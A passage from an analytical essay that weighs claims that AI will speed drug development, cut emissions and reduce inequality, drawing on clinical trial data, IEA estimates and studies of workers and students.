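Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years but had not yet published. For three of those years they used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts and shared key findings with it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists cannot access them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system.

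NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, but outsiders have only the company's word that it did not. One test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen group first shared its results. For that, Anthropic would have to release the exact prompts, which its scientists left out of their report.

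Even if Claude found the system independently, nobody yet knows what the system does or has shown that it edits genes, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Amodei also used the word "preliminary" when he told the UN Security Council about the discovery, but he added that the system might be a new way of editing genes.

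The two groups used the same model in opposite ways. In Copenhagen, the researchers chose the question and pursued it for years while Claude helped with code and drafts, which is augmentation. At Anthropic, the agents decided which leads to follow and people did the experiments, much as Amodei imagines for his virtual biologist. The agents did a specialist's screening work in less than a day, but people still have to do more experiments to find out what the enzymes do.

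### Designing the molecule

A drug usually works by fitting into a pocket on its target protein, so designers want to know the protein's shape. A laboratory could once spend months or years on a single structure. AlphaFold learned to predict shapes from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already solved. It also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, because distant points on the chain that tend to change together probably touch when it folds. AlphaFold's second version won the field's blind prediction contest in 2020 by a wide margin, and Google DeepMind later released predicted structures for some 200 million proteins. Most biologists have gained from having AI take over this laborious task. They now routinely look up a predicted shape, then use experiments to check the parts that matter to them.

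AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins join with other molecules, including drugs. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that Hassabis also runs, has since built a system called IsoDDE. On the hardest test of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, IsoDDE scored 50 percent and AlphaFold 3 scored 23 percent, according to Dubach's personal blog post *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* (2026). Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026, the most in the industry's history. It had not yet put a drug into human trials or named its candidates, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

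Rentosertib, a drug from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, best shows how much time AI can save. It is being tested as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that existing drugs slow but do not reverse. The company's software ranked possible targets and proposed a protein called TNIK. A second program generated and improved a molecule to block it, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). This work took Insilico about 18 months, according to the review article that gives 4 to 5 years as the usual time.

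The next stages took much longer. Rentosertib entered phase 1 in 2021. The phase 2a trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China. For 12 weeks, each patient took either a placebo or rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that, on average, it rose by 98.4 millilitres in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

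This result is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients. The 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of averages that fit the data reasonably well, were about 11 to 186 millilitres for the 60 mg group and about −116 to 76 millilitres for the placebo group. They overlap a good deal, and 12 weeks is a short time to study a disease that worsens over years.

Insilico gave the first phase 3 patient the drug on 9 September 2026. The company plans to follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Approval would then come in 2029 or 2030, eight or nine years after the first trial in people began. AI seems to have cut about three years from a process that would otherwise have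 taken about 13, a speed-up of roughly 1.3 times, which is consistent with Amdahl's law when only the early steps get faster.

### Fewer failures

AI could also help by choosing drug candidates that are less likely to fail. Suppose companies start human trials of 100 candidates every year, the trials take ten years, and 10 percent of candidates win approval. If better targets and molecules raised that share to 20 percent, each year's group would yield 20 approved drugs instead of 10, although the trials would still take ten years.

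The extra drugs arrive late, however, because the candidates already in trials predate the better ones. The table counts approvals from the day the better candidates enter trials or the faster trials begin.

| Change | Approvals in the first 10 years | Approvals in the first 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150 |
| 20% of new candidates succeed | 100 | 200 |
| Trials of new candidates take 5 years | 150 | 200 |
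| Both | 200 | 300 |

Doubling the success rate adds nothing in the first ten years. Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years therefore depends on much shorter trials, however good AI becomes at choosing treatments that will work.

Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at finding compounds that succeed in clinical trials. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) looked at 75 compounds from biotechnology companies built around AI that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with phase 1 results, 21 had succeeded, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. In phase 2, 4 out of 10 had succeeded.

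The phase 1 rate of about 87 percent looks remarkable against the historical range of 40 to 65 percent that analysts usually cite, but only good against the FDA's figure of about 70 percent. A sample of 24 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68 to 97 percent. The phase 2 result is almost uninformative, since 4 successes in 10 fit a true rate between about 12 and 74 percent. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results came from the companies themselves, and that "AI-discovered" covered everything from a little help at the start to a fully automated search.

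Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a newer count that includes only programmes that IQVIA had verified as using AI. Among those at small companies over the latest three years, 75 percent passed phase 1, a much higher rate than for similar programmes without AI. Their phase 2 success rate was about the same as that of the other programmes, and too few had finished phase 3 to analyse. Roland warns that the group is small, and the industry's overall success rate did not change.

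Other sources also report an advantage in phase 2. PitchBook, which sells data to investors, puts the success rate at 40 percent for companies built around AI and 29 percent for the industry, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* puts the rates at 45 and 29 percent, based on limited clinical data. IQVIA's comparison is more careful because it matches small companies with small companies.

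If AI helps more in phase 1 than in phase 2, the reason may be that phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps the patient. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at designing the molecule but has not yet reduced the risk of choosing the wrong biology. Andreas Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, suspect that the phase 1 advantage arises partly because most AI programmes work on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely. Gains in phase 2 would also matter more. Raising the phase 1 success rate from 70 to 87 percent increases the overall chance of success by only about a quarter, whereas doubling the phase 2 rate would double it.

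Zasocitinib, the AI-assisted drug closest to approval, fits Bender's point. It is a once-daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis that blocks TYK2, a target for which Bristol Myers Squibb already sells a drug. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two phase 3 trials it cleared at least 90 percent of the affected skin in 61.3 and 51.9 percent of patients, compared with 5 and 4 percent on placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a later trial, the share of patients whose skin cleared completely was more than 2.5 times as high on zasocitinib as on the Bristol Myers Squibb drug. Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, says the FDA has accepted the application and expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

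AI's share of the credit for zasocitinib is open to dispute, because Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

Several others have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it did not get past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment. Failures are normal in drug development, so these few do not show that AI does worse than people, but they do show that AI can pick a plausible target that turns out not to matter.

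### Could trials be shorter?

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large trials to show that it does more good than harm. Better drugs would need smaller ones. The usual rule of thumb for comparing a drug with a placebo is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where n is the number of patients in each group and d is the size of the drug's effect, measured against the normal variation between patients. An effect of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while an effect of 0.4 needs about 100. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter of the patients. If recruitment took 16 months before, it might now take four. If each patient must take the drug for a year, though, the trial shrinks from 28 months to 16, and no improvement in the drug removes that last year.

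Amodei's best example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in about nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough, and that about a year for a drug would fit his forecast. But the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months to show whether the vaccines worked, and governments had paid for factories in advance. The early clearances were also for emergency use, and the first full US approval came in August 2021. Few diseases offer such conditions. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug, for example, has to wait while patients slowly decline.

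Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. Cancer trials often record how long a tumour takes to grow instead of how long the patient lives. In November 2026 the FDA refused to approve ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug developed without AI, partly because it had delayed tumour growth without convincingly extending life. Patients on it survived a median of 16.8 months, against 14 months with chemotherapy and a placebo, a difference too uncertain to count as proof. Its developers had also saved time by carrying patients over from an earlier Chinese trial, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny*. As a result, the median follow-up was 32.7 months for Asian patients and only 9.2 for Western ones, and the FDA doubted that the findings applied to Americans. The FDA recommended a new trial, which may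 take longer than the time the developers saved.

Amodei could fairly answer that 2.8 extra months is the kind of marginal benefit he has in mind, and that nobody would have argued over a drug that doubled survival. He also hopes AI will build simulations that predict a drug's effects in people. Since 2022, US law has allowed companies to offer evidence from such simulations in place of some animal tests.

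Simulating a whole patient is much harder. A model can learn only from what researchers have measured, and they often start a trial because nobody knows how the target behaves in people. Researchers would also have to check the simulation against real trials before regulators could trust it. Insilico's work on ageing shows how long such checks can take. The company reports that patients who took rentosertib had a lower "biological age" afterwards on six ageing clocks, which estimate age from measurements of the body. If such clocks predicted how long people live, a trial of a drug against ageing could take months instead of decades. But researchers would have to follow people for many years to confirm that they do.

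Looser rules would help most where the delay is administrative. Regulators could review data as it arrives, and companies could prepare the next trial before the last one ends, which would shorten the gaps that IQVIA complains about. AI could help find eligible patients and write the paperwork. None of this would lower the standard of evidence, so these should be the easiest trial reforms to agree on.

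The harder argument is over safety, where it matters whether a side effect is rare or slow. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, researchers can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than 1 person in 1,000. With 30,000 people they could rule out harms ten times rarer, so larger trials can give more certainty about rare effects without taking longer. But if a drug causes cancer after eight years, following a million patients for one year will not reveal it. Regulators can approve the drug earlier and monitor the people who take it. This may be reasonable for someone who is dying, but the patients bear the risk in the meantime.

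### Treatments that do not reach patients

Amodei is optimistic about the last step, writing that drug development is cumbersome but that doctors generally use a drug once companies have developed it. Medicine has a good record of adopting its inventions compared with nuclear power or supersonic flight. For many diseases, though, the remedy already exists and people die anyway. Antibiotics cure most tuberculosis in about six months, yet the disease kills more than a million people a year, according to the World Health Organization. Hepatitis C has been curable with a few months of tablets for over a decade, but some 50 million people still have it. Pills for high blood pressure are cheap and familiar, yet fewer than a quarter of adults with the condition have it under control.

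These patients need a diagnosis, a clinic they can reach, a steady supply of pills, money to pay for them and someone to help them finish the course. A better search for molecules provides none of these. Amodei partly concedes this when he says that whether the world eradicates infectious diseases everywhere or only in some places will depend on poverty and inequality.

But better drugs can make delivery easier. Older treatments for hepatitis C meant up to a year of injections with harsh side effects, and the tablets that replaced them are far simpler for a small clinic to give. A single injection that cured tuberculosis would do more for patients in remote villages than a slightly stronger version of the current pills. AI could help design one if someone made ease of delivery the goal, but drug companies have little reason to do so when the patients who would benefit most cannot pay.

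## Climate change: how much of the problem AI can help with

As with tuberculosis, much of the remedy for climate change already exists. Solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars are on sale, yet burning fuel still released about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) in 2024. *Energy and AI* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projects that the world will warm by about 2.4°C by 2100 if governments keep their October 2024 policies. The Paris Agreement's goal is to try to limit warming to 1.5°C.

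Cutting emissions takes three kinds of work. Scientists and engineers have to invent new clean technology where the existing kind is too expensive or doesn't work well enough. Operators have to run power grids, factories and vehicles on less fuel. Companies and governments have to build the clean technology that already works, and someone has to pay for it. More intelligence would help a good deal with invention and operation but less with construction and finance, where shortages of other things would limit progress first.

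### Inventing cheaper technology

The International Energy Agency has estimated that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a reason to use AI for discovery.

Much of this work is a search for materials. One family of crystals, the perovskites, could make solar panels cheaper and smaller, but researchers have made less than 0.01 percent of the possible ones, according to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system for predicting which crystals would be stable. GNoME altered known crystals, estimated the energy of each new structure with a neural network, checked the promising ones with a slower physics calculation, and trained the network on the results. DeepMind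 listed about 2.2 million new structures and judged some 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth making.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce to be useful. A robotic laboratory in Berkeley, which drew partly on DeepMind's predictions, had reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Another group of chemists reanalysed its data and concluded that none of them was new. In many cases, each kind of atom had its own fixed place in the predicted crystal, while the real material was a known one in which the atoms were mixed at random.

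Later systems start from the property an engineer wants. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in 2025, generates crystals to a specification. Its developers asked for a certain stiffness, made one of the proposed materials and measured a value about 15 percent below the target. A chemist later argued that this material, too, had been known for decades. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) describes a more practical case. An American laboratory used AI to predict the properties of battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard calculation, which cut the screening from years to days. It found a candidate that might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70 percent. One material for a specific purpose is more useful than a long list of crystals, but the laboratory still has to turn it into a battery that survives years of charging and that a factory can make cheaply.

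Those later steps have usually been slow. For technologies such as air conditioning, solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, the IEA found that it took more than 30 years on average to go from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach the mass market. If AI halved the time to first sale, a technology invented in 2026 would go on sale in 2041 and reach the mass market in 2061, too late to do much for a 2050 target. The second stage can go faster. Electric cars went from 0.01 percent of global car sales in 2010 to more than 20 percent in 2024, helped by subsidies and by very large factories in China. Governments and manufacturers are responsible for those, though AI can help a factory find faults sooner, since a large battery plant can produce 10 billion data points a day, far more than its engineers could read.

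Fusion power shows a similar gap between solving one problem and having a product. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a neural network in a simulator to adjust the magnets that hold hot plasma in place, then used it to control a real reactor. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI to predict a dangerous instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to steer away from it. These are real advances, because plasma changes too fast for a person to control by hand. But nobody has built a fusion power station, which would also need walls that can withstand years of neutron bombardment, a supply of fuel, and more electricity coming out than going in.

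### Running existing systems better

So far, AI has done more for the climate in operations. Weather forecasting is the clearest success. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of physics for each one on a supercomputer. A machine-learned model is trained on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and it repeats that step until it has a forecast for ten days or more. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which serves national weather services, put such a model into daily operation in February 2025. It reported that the model was up to 20 percent better than its physics-based model on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The Centre kept running the older model, partly because the new one needs a physics-based estimate of the current weather to start from.

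Better wind forecasts can cut emissions because grid operators keep fossil-fuel plants on standby in case the wind drops. In Chile, an AI model up to 15 percent more accurate than the previous standard has let the grid take more wind power and waste less of it, according to the IEA. In eight European countries, software controls the heating and cooling of 250,000 buildings and can lower demand by 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, when the grid is short of power. A Brazilian steel company uses AI to predict the temperature inside a blast furnace, which reduces the fuel used per tonne of iron. The IEA also thinks AI could free up as much as 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines.

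Few of these gains have spread. The IEA describes most successes as individual cases, and blames poor data, a lack of digital skills, worries about cyberattacks and the way regulators pay utilities. In many places a utility earns a fixed return on what it spends on equipment. If the return is 10 percent, a new power line costing $100 million brings in $10 million a year. Software that frees the same capacity for $2 million brings in $200,000, so the utility has good reason to build the line. Regulators could change that incentive by changing the rule, but better software would not.

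### Two estimates of the possible savings

The IEA has tried to estimate how much CO2 the known applications of AI would avoid if they spread, leaving out any new inventions. It took savings that companies had achieved in practice, such as 5 to 10 percent of a vehicle's fuel from better routes and driving, or about 10 percent of a building's energy from better control of heating and cooling. It applied these across industry, transport and buildings, at rates that depended on how digital each sector and country already was. The IEA calculated that this would avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, about 4 percent of emissions from energy.

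The calculation assumes that companies and governments overcome most of the barriers to adoption, but in 2025 the IEA saw "no momentum" that could ensure this. In its 2026 update, the agency estimated the potential energy saving at 13.5 exajoules by 2035, which is about 3 percent of the energy consumers use today and more than Indonesia uses in a year. It warned that AI cannot replace ordinary policies on efficiency and clean technology.

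Stern and his co-authors get a larger figure, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from just three sectors. They count all greenhouse gases, including methane from cattle, and they include the faster spread of clean products. They assume that adoption of these products follows an S-curve, as it usually does for new products, starting slowly, speeding up and then slowing again. They rated each product on price, appeal and how easily people can get it, judged how far AI would raise those ratings by 2035, and read the resulting market share off the curve.

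| Sector | Cut in 2035 (billion tonnes) | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | AI raises the output that grids get from each solar panel and wind turbine by up to 20 percent |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | Substitutes take 18 to 50 percent of the market, compared with 8 to 14 percent otherwise |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5 to 0.6 | More people share vehicles, and electric ones become cheaper and easier to charge |

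Nearly all the difference between the low and high totals comes from food. To reach 3 billion tonnes, AI would have to help make substitutes that taste as good as meat and dairy and cost no more in every category, and up to half of the market would have to switch to them within about a decade. Laboratories may soon produce a better protein, but people are attached to what they eat. The power estimate is also ambitious. AI cannot increase the amount of sunlight, so the extra output would have to come from electricity that grids now waste, or from better equipment in better places.

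Stern and colleagues based the ratings partly on expert opinion. Systemiq, a consultancy that employs several of the co-authors, holds the underlying data, which are not open because they are sensitive. Still, the paper improves on earlier estimates of 1.5 to 4 percent of global emissions by 2030, from Microsoft and PwC, and 5 to 10 percent, from Google and BCG. Neither of those studies was peer reviewed, and Microsoft and Google sell AI. According to a comment Systemiq published on the paper, companies may have little commercial reason to use AI in these ways unless governments give them one.

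The IEA and Stern figures overlap less than they seem to. The IEA left out food and most of the gains from running wind and solar farms better, while Stern and his co-authors left out factories, buildings and lorries. Both estimate what software much like today's could do if people used it widely, so neither depends on AGI.

### What the computers emit

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025. The IEA expects about 950 in 2030, or 3 percent of the world's electricity. These figures cover everything data centres do, including email and video, because companies don't publish AI's share. In 2025, demand from data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50 percent, about three times as fast as the total.

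The IEA attributes about 180 million tonnes of CO2 to the 415 TWh, or 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. At the same rate, the 2025 figure is about 210 million tonnes. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a central projection of about 1,190 TWh and 350 million tonnes for 2035. That implies only 0.29 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, because the agency expects cleaner grids. At the 2024 rate, the same electricity would cause about 520 million tonnes. In RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, IEA analysts give 500 million tonnes for 2035 if data centres grow faster than expected.

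Stern and his co-authors allow for much more, 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. They assumed that the emissions factors they used would not improve after 2022 and, for the top of the range, that AI would spread very quickly. The IEA's later projections fall towards the lower end of this range.

The energy used per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but demand has grown faster. A simple text answer takes less electricity than running a television for the same time, while videos and long tasks by agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more. The models that balance grids or run furnaces are usually small and use very little. Large general models therefore account for most of the growth in electricity use, while most of the proven savings come from small specialised ones. The savings from the small models do not excuse the emissions of the large ones, though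 whether the benefits need general systems is a separate question.

### Rebound

When saving energy makes an activity cheaper, people do more of it, which cancels some of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If self-driving software cut the energy a car uses per kilometre by 20 percent, but its owner, now free to sleep or work on the way, drove 25 percent further, the car would use as much energy as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Some bus passengers may also switch to cars, which would add to energy use.

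AI can make fossil fuels cheaper too, since oil companies use it to find and pump oil. A 10 percent fall in the price of petrol and diesel raises consumption by 1 to 3 percent (a price elasticity of −0.1 to −0.3). The IEA estimated that if crude oil became $10 a barrel cheaper, people would burn enough extra fuel to emit as much as 20 million cars. The $10 was only an illustration, and the IEA gave no upper limit for rebound overall. Stern and his co-authors left rebound out, and suggested that it could also help, for example if the energy saved went into capturing carbon.

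Faster economic growth has a similar effect on a larger scale. Using a model by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the IEA estimated in 2026 that AI could raise world output by 1.3 to 3.8 percent and energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6 percent by 2035. If emissions rose by the same percentage as energy demand, from about 35 billion tonnes a year, that would add roughly 300 to 900 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

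The table combines these numbers for 2035, using the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes as the saving from full adoption, an assumed rebound that cancels a fifth of any saving, and data-centre emissions of 350 million tonnes. A minus sign means lower emissions.

| Share of full adoption reached | Saving after rebound (million tonnes) | Net change, with data centres | Net change if AI adds a little to growth | Net change if AI adds more to growth |
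|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,120 | −770 | −470 | +130 |
| Half | 560 | −210 | +90 | +690 |
| A quarter | 280 | +70 | +370 | +970 |

The IEA cautions against adding these effects up, because it is fairly sure about data centres and much less sure about growth. The growth columns probably overstate the harm, since much of the extra output would be services in rich countries, which use relatively little energy. They also leave out invention and food. Even half of the lower Stern estimate would outweigh everything in the table. But the table does show how much depends on adoption, since data centres are already being built while most of the savings still depend on people acting to achieve them.

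Even the best result in the table is only about 2 percent of present emissions. Today's AI is therefore a fairly small part of the climate problem, both in the emissions it causes and in those it could help avoid.

### Building what already works

Supporters of AGI argue that it would do more than balance grids. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects powerful AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and laboratory-grown meat. It might also help people choose climate measures and carry them out. Researchers have already used machine learning to identify which of about 1,500 climate policies from 41 countries cut emissions most. AGI might draft laws, find compromises between governments, design power lines to address nearby residents' objections, and prepare permit applications in days. It might also do engineering work for countries that have too few engineers.

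Better information would help clean energy projects get financing. Africa has about 60 percent of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2 percent of clean energy investment in 2023, according to a paper by Stern and colleagues. Lenders charge more where they see more risk, which matters for solar power because nearly all of its cost is upfront. A $100 million solar farm repaid over 25 years costs about $7.1 million a year at 5 percent interest and $12.8 million at 12 percent, making the same electricity about 80 percent more expensive. Stern and his co-authors think AI could pool data on how past projects turned out and show lenders where they have overestimated the risk. That would help sound projects that lenders wrongly consider risky, but not those where the risk is real, such as a project whose only customer is a state utility that may not pay its bills. The investment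 involved is also large, at least $4 trillion a year worldwide by 2030 on the estimate the paper cites.

The AI companies' own construction suggests that money and expertise don't remove the delays in building energy infrastructure. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, largely on data centres, and have some of the world's best engineers and AI systems. Yet Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, with delays measured in years. Some American developers have turned to generating their own power from gas. To be reliable, such a plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses, and only about a fifth of the projects had begun clearing land or building by early 2026. Wind farms face many of the same delays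 with much less money behind them.

This is weak evidence about AGI, which might design a transformer that is easier to make or run the factory that makes it. Some of the waiting is office work. A grid operator has to study how a new power station would affect the rest of the network before connecting it, and AI could speed up those studies. Other delays come from disagreement. A coal town may oppose the closure of its mine even if it accepts every climate forecast, and countries have argued for decades over who should pay. A good mediator could sometimes find a bargain that both sides had missed, but nobody has shown that AI can do this between governments with opposed interests. The race to build AI may even make bargaining harder. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an Oxford researcher argues that the race undermines the trust countries need to work together on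 climate change.

Permits and public hearings are slow partly because they give people a say over what others build near their homes. Governments can shorten them, and the IEA recommends faster permits for data centres and the power they need. An AI that sped up approval of a power line would extend residents' abilities, as the amplifier claim promises, if it did so by helping them understand and improve the plan, but not if it saved the same time by deciding without them.

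## Inequality: who gains when expertise becomes cheap

No single number measures inequality. Developers who promise that AI will reduce it are treating at least three gaps as one: between strong and weak workers in the same trade, between people who can consult an expert and people who can't, and between rich and poor countries. AI can narrow one of these gaps while widening another. For example, a help-desk agent in Nairobi might catch up with the best agent in her office in the same year that the office loses its contract to a chatbot.

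### Workers in the same trade

The best-known evidence comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 agents who gave technical help by chat for a business software company. An assistant built on a GPT model read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. In the first version of their paper, *Generative AI at Work* (2023), agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34 percent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing.

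The assistant probably passed on what the best agents did. It had learned from the company's past conversations, and *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of early research, notes that weaker agents began to write more like strong ones. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang reported a similar result in *Science* the same year. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work about 18 percent better. People who had done badly on an earlier task without AI gained the most. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it used an early model and tasks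 that required no knowledge of a particular client or firm. But it did much to spread the idea that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers.

Some newer studies find that AI helps experienced workers more. In *Science* in 2026, Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs and colleagues estimated how much of the code published online by some 160,000 programmers was written by AI. Less experienced programmers used AI more, but only experienced ones clearly produced more because of it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that AI improved the agents' conversations with customers but did not help them solve more problems. AI also disrupted the routines of the best agents, so the gap between them and the other agents may have narrowed partly because their performance fell.

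Experience with AI seems to help too. In the March edition of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points between people doing the same narrow task. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. People who got nothing from Claude had also presumably stopped using it, so the gap may come as much from their leaving as from what the remaining users learned. If practice does explain the gap, early users will keep getting further ahead.

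Even if novices catch up, experts may lose income. An experienced worker earns more because few people can do what she does. Suppose a support firm pays its workers $10 for each case they resolve. A novice resolves 10 cases a day and earns $100, while an expert resolves 16 and earns $160. An AI assistant then raises novices to 14 cases a day and leaves experts at 16. The firm can now get nearly expert output from people who are easy to hire, so it has less reason to pay $10 a case. If it cuts the rate to $8, novices earn $112 and experts earn $128. The gap in daily pay shrinks from $60 to $16, mostly because experts earn less.

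This outcome isn't certain, even when a technology narrows the gap between novices and experts. Demand for support may grow enough to keep pay up, or experts may move to cases that the assistant can't handle. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors measured agents' output at one company, so their study doesn't show what happened to pay across the trade. It does seem hard on the best agents, though, that their conversations helped train the assistant that eroded their advantage.

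Anthropic (2026) analysed survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users in its June index. Respondents early in their careers gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could do, and they worried most about losing their jobs. The sample is far from typical, since about 30 percent worked in computing, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Still, their worry is reasonable, because a tool that can bring a beginner close to an expert's output may soon be able to produce that output without the beginner.

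### People who cannot reach an expert

The case for AGI as an amplifier is strongest for a pupil whose school lacks good English teaching. Cheap expertise gives her something she did not have, and she has no expert's pay to lose.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank working paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in public secondary schools in Edo State, Nigeria. Students in their first year of senior secondary school spent six weeks in an after-school programme, practising English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided them. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. On English alone, the programme's main aim, they scored 0.23 standard deviations higher, which would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 59%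 of classmates.

The World Bank's *People-centered AI in education* equates the 0.31 gain with 1.5 to 2 years of typical schooling. The comparison looks impressive partly because a typical year adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations on these figures. At the same rate, the English gain is worth 1.1 to 1.5 years, still a lot for six weeks. De Simone and colleagues also judged the programme among the most cost-effective ways of improving learning.

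It is less clear how much of this came from the AI, because the comparison group had no programme. The effect therefore includes extra hours of English and a teacher's attention as well as the chatbot. According to The Decoder, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thinks the teachers probably mattered a great deal and points out that the project was short and small. Students in the programme also did better in other subjects in their final exams months later. Students at every level gained, but those who already had better marks gained more.

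Nicholas Otis and colleagues found a sharper split in Kenya. They recruited 640 small business owners, including food sellers, farmers and car wash operators, and gave half of them a business adviser that ran on GPT-4 and answered over WhatsApp. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* says the trial ran from May to November 2023, and that 80 percent of the owners had never used a generative AI tool. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse with it, and those who had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better, according to *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

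The stronger and weaker owners seem to have differed in which advice they followed. Otis and colleagues found no sign that the stronger owners asked better questions or that the adviser gave the two groups different advice. Advice that sounds sensible can hurt a business. Suppose a woman sells 100 meals a day at 200 shillings each, and each meal costs her 150, so she makes 5,000 shillings a day. If she follows a chatbot's suggestion to cut prices by 10 percent to attract customers, her profit per meal falls from 50 shillings to 30, and she has to sell 167 meals a day to make what she made before. An owner who knows her margins would ignore the suggestion.

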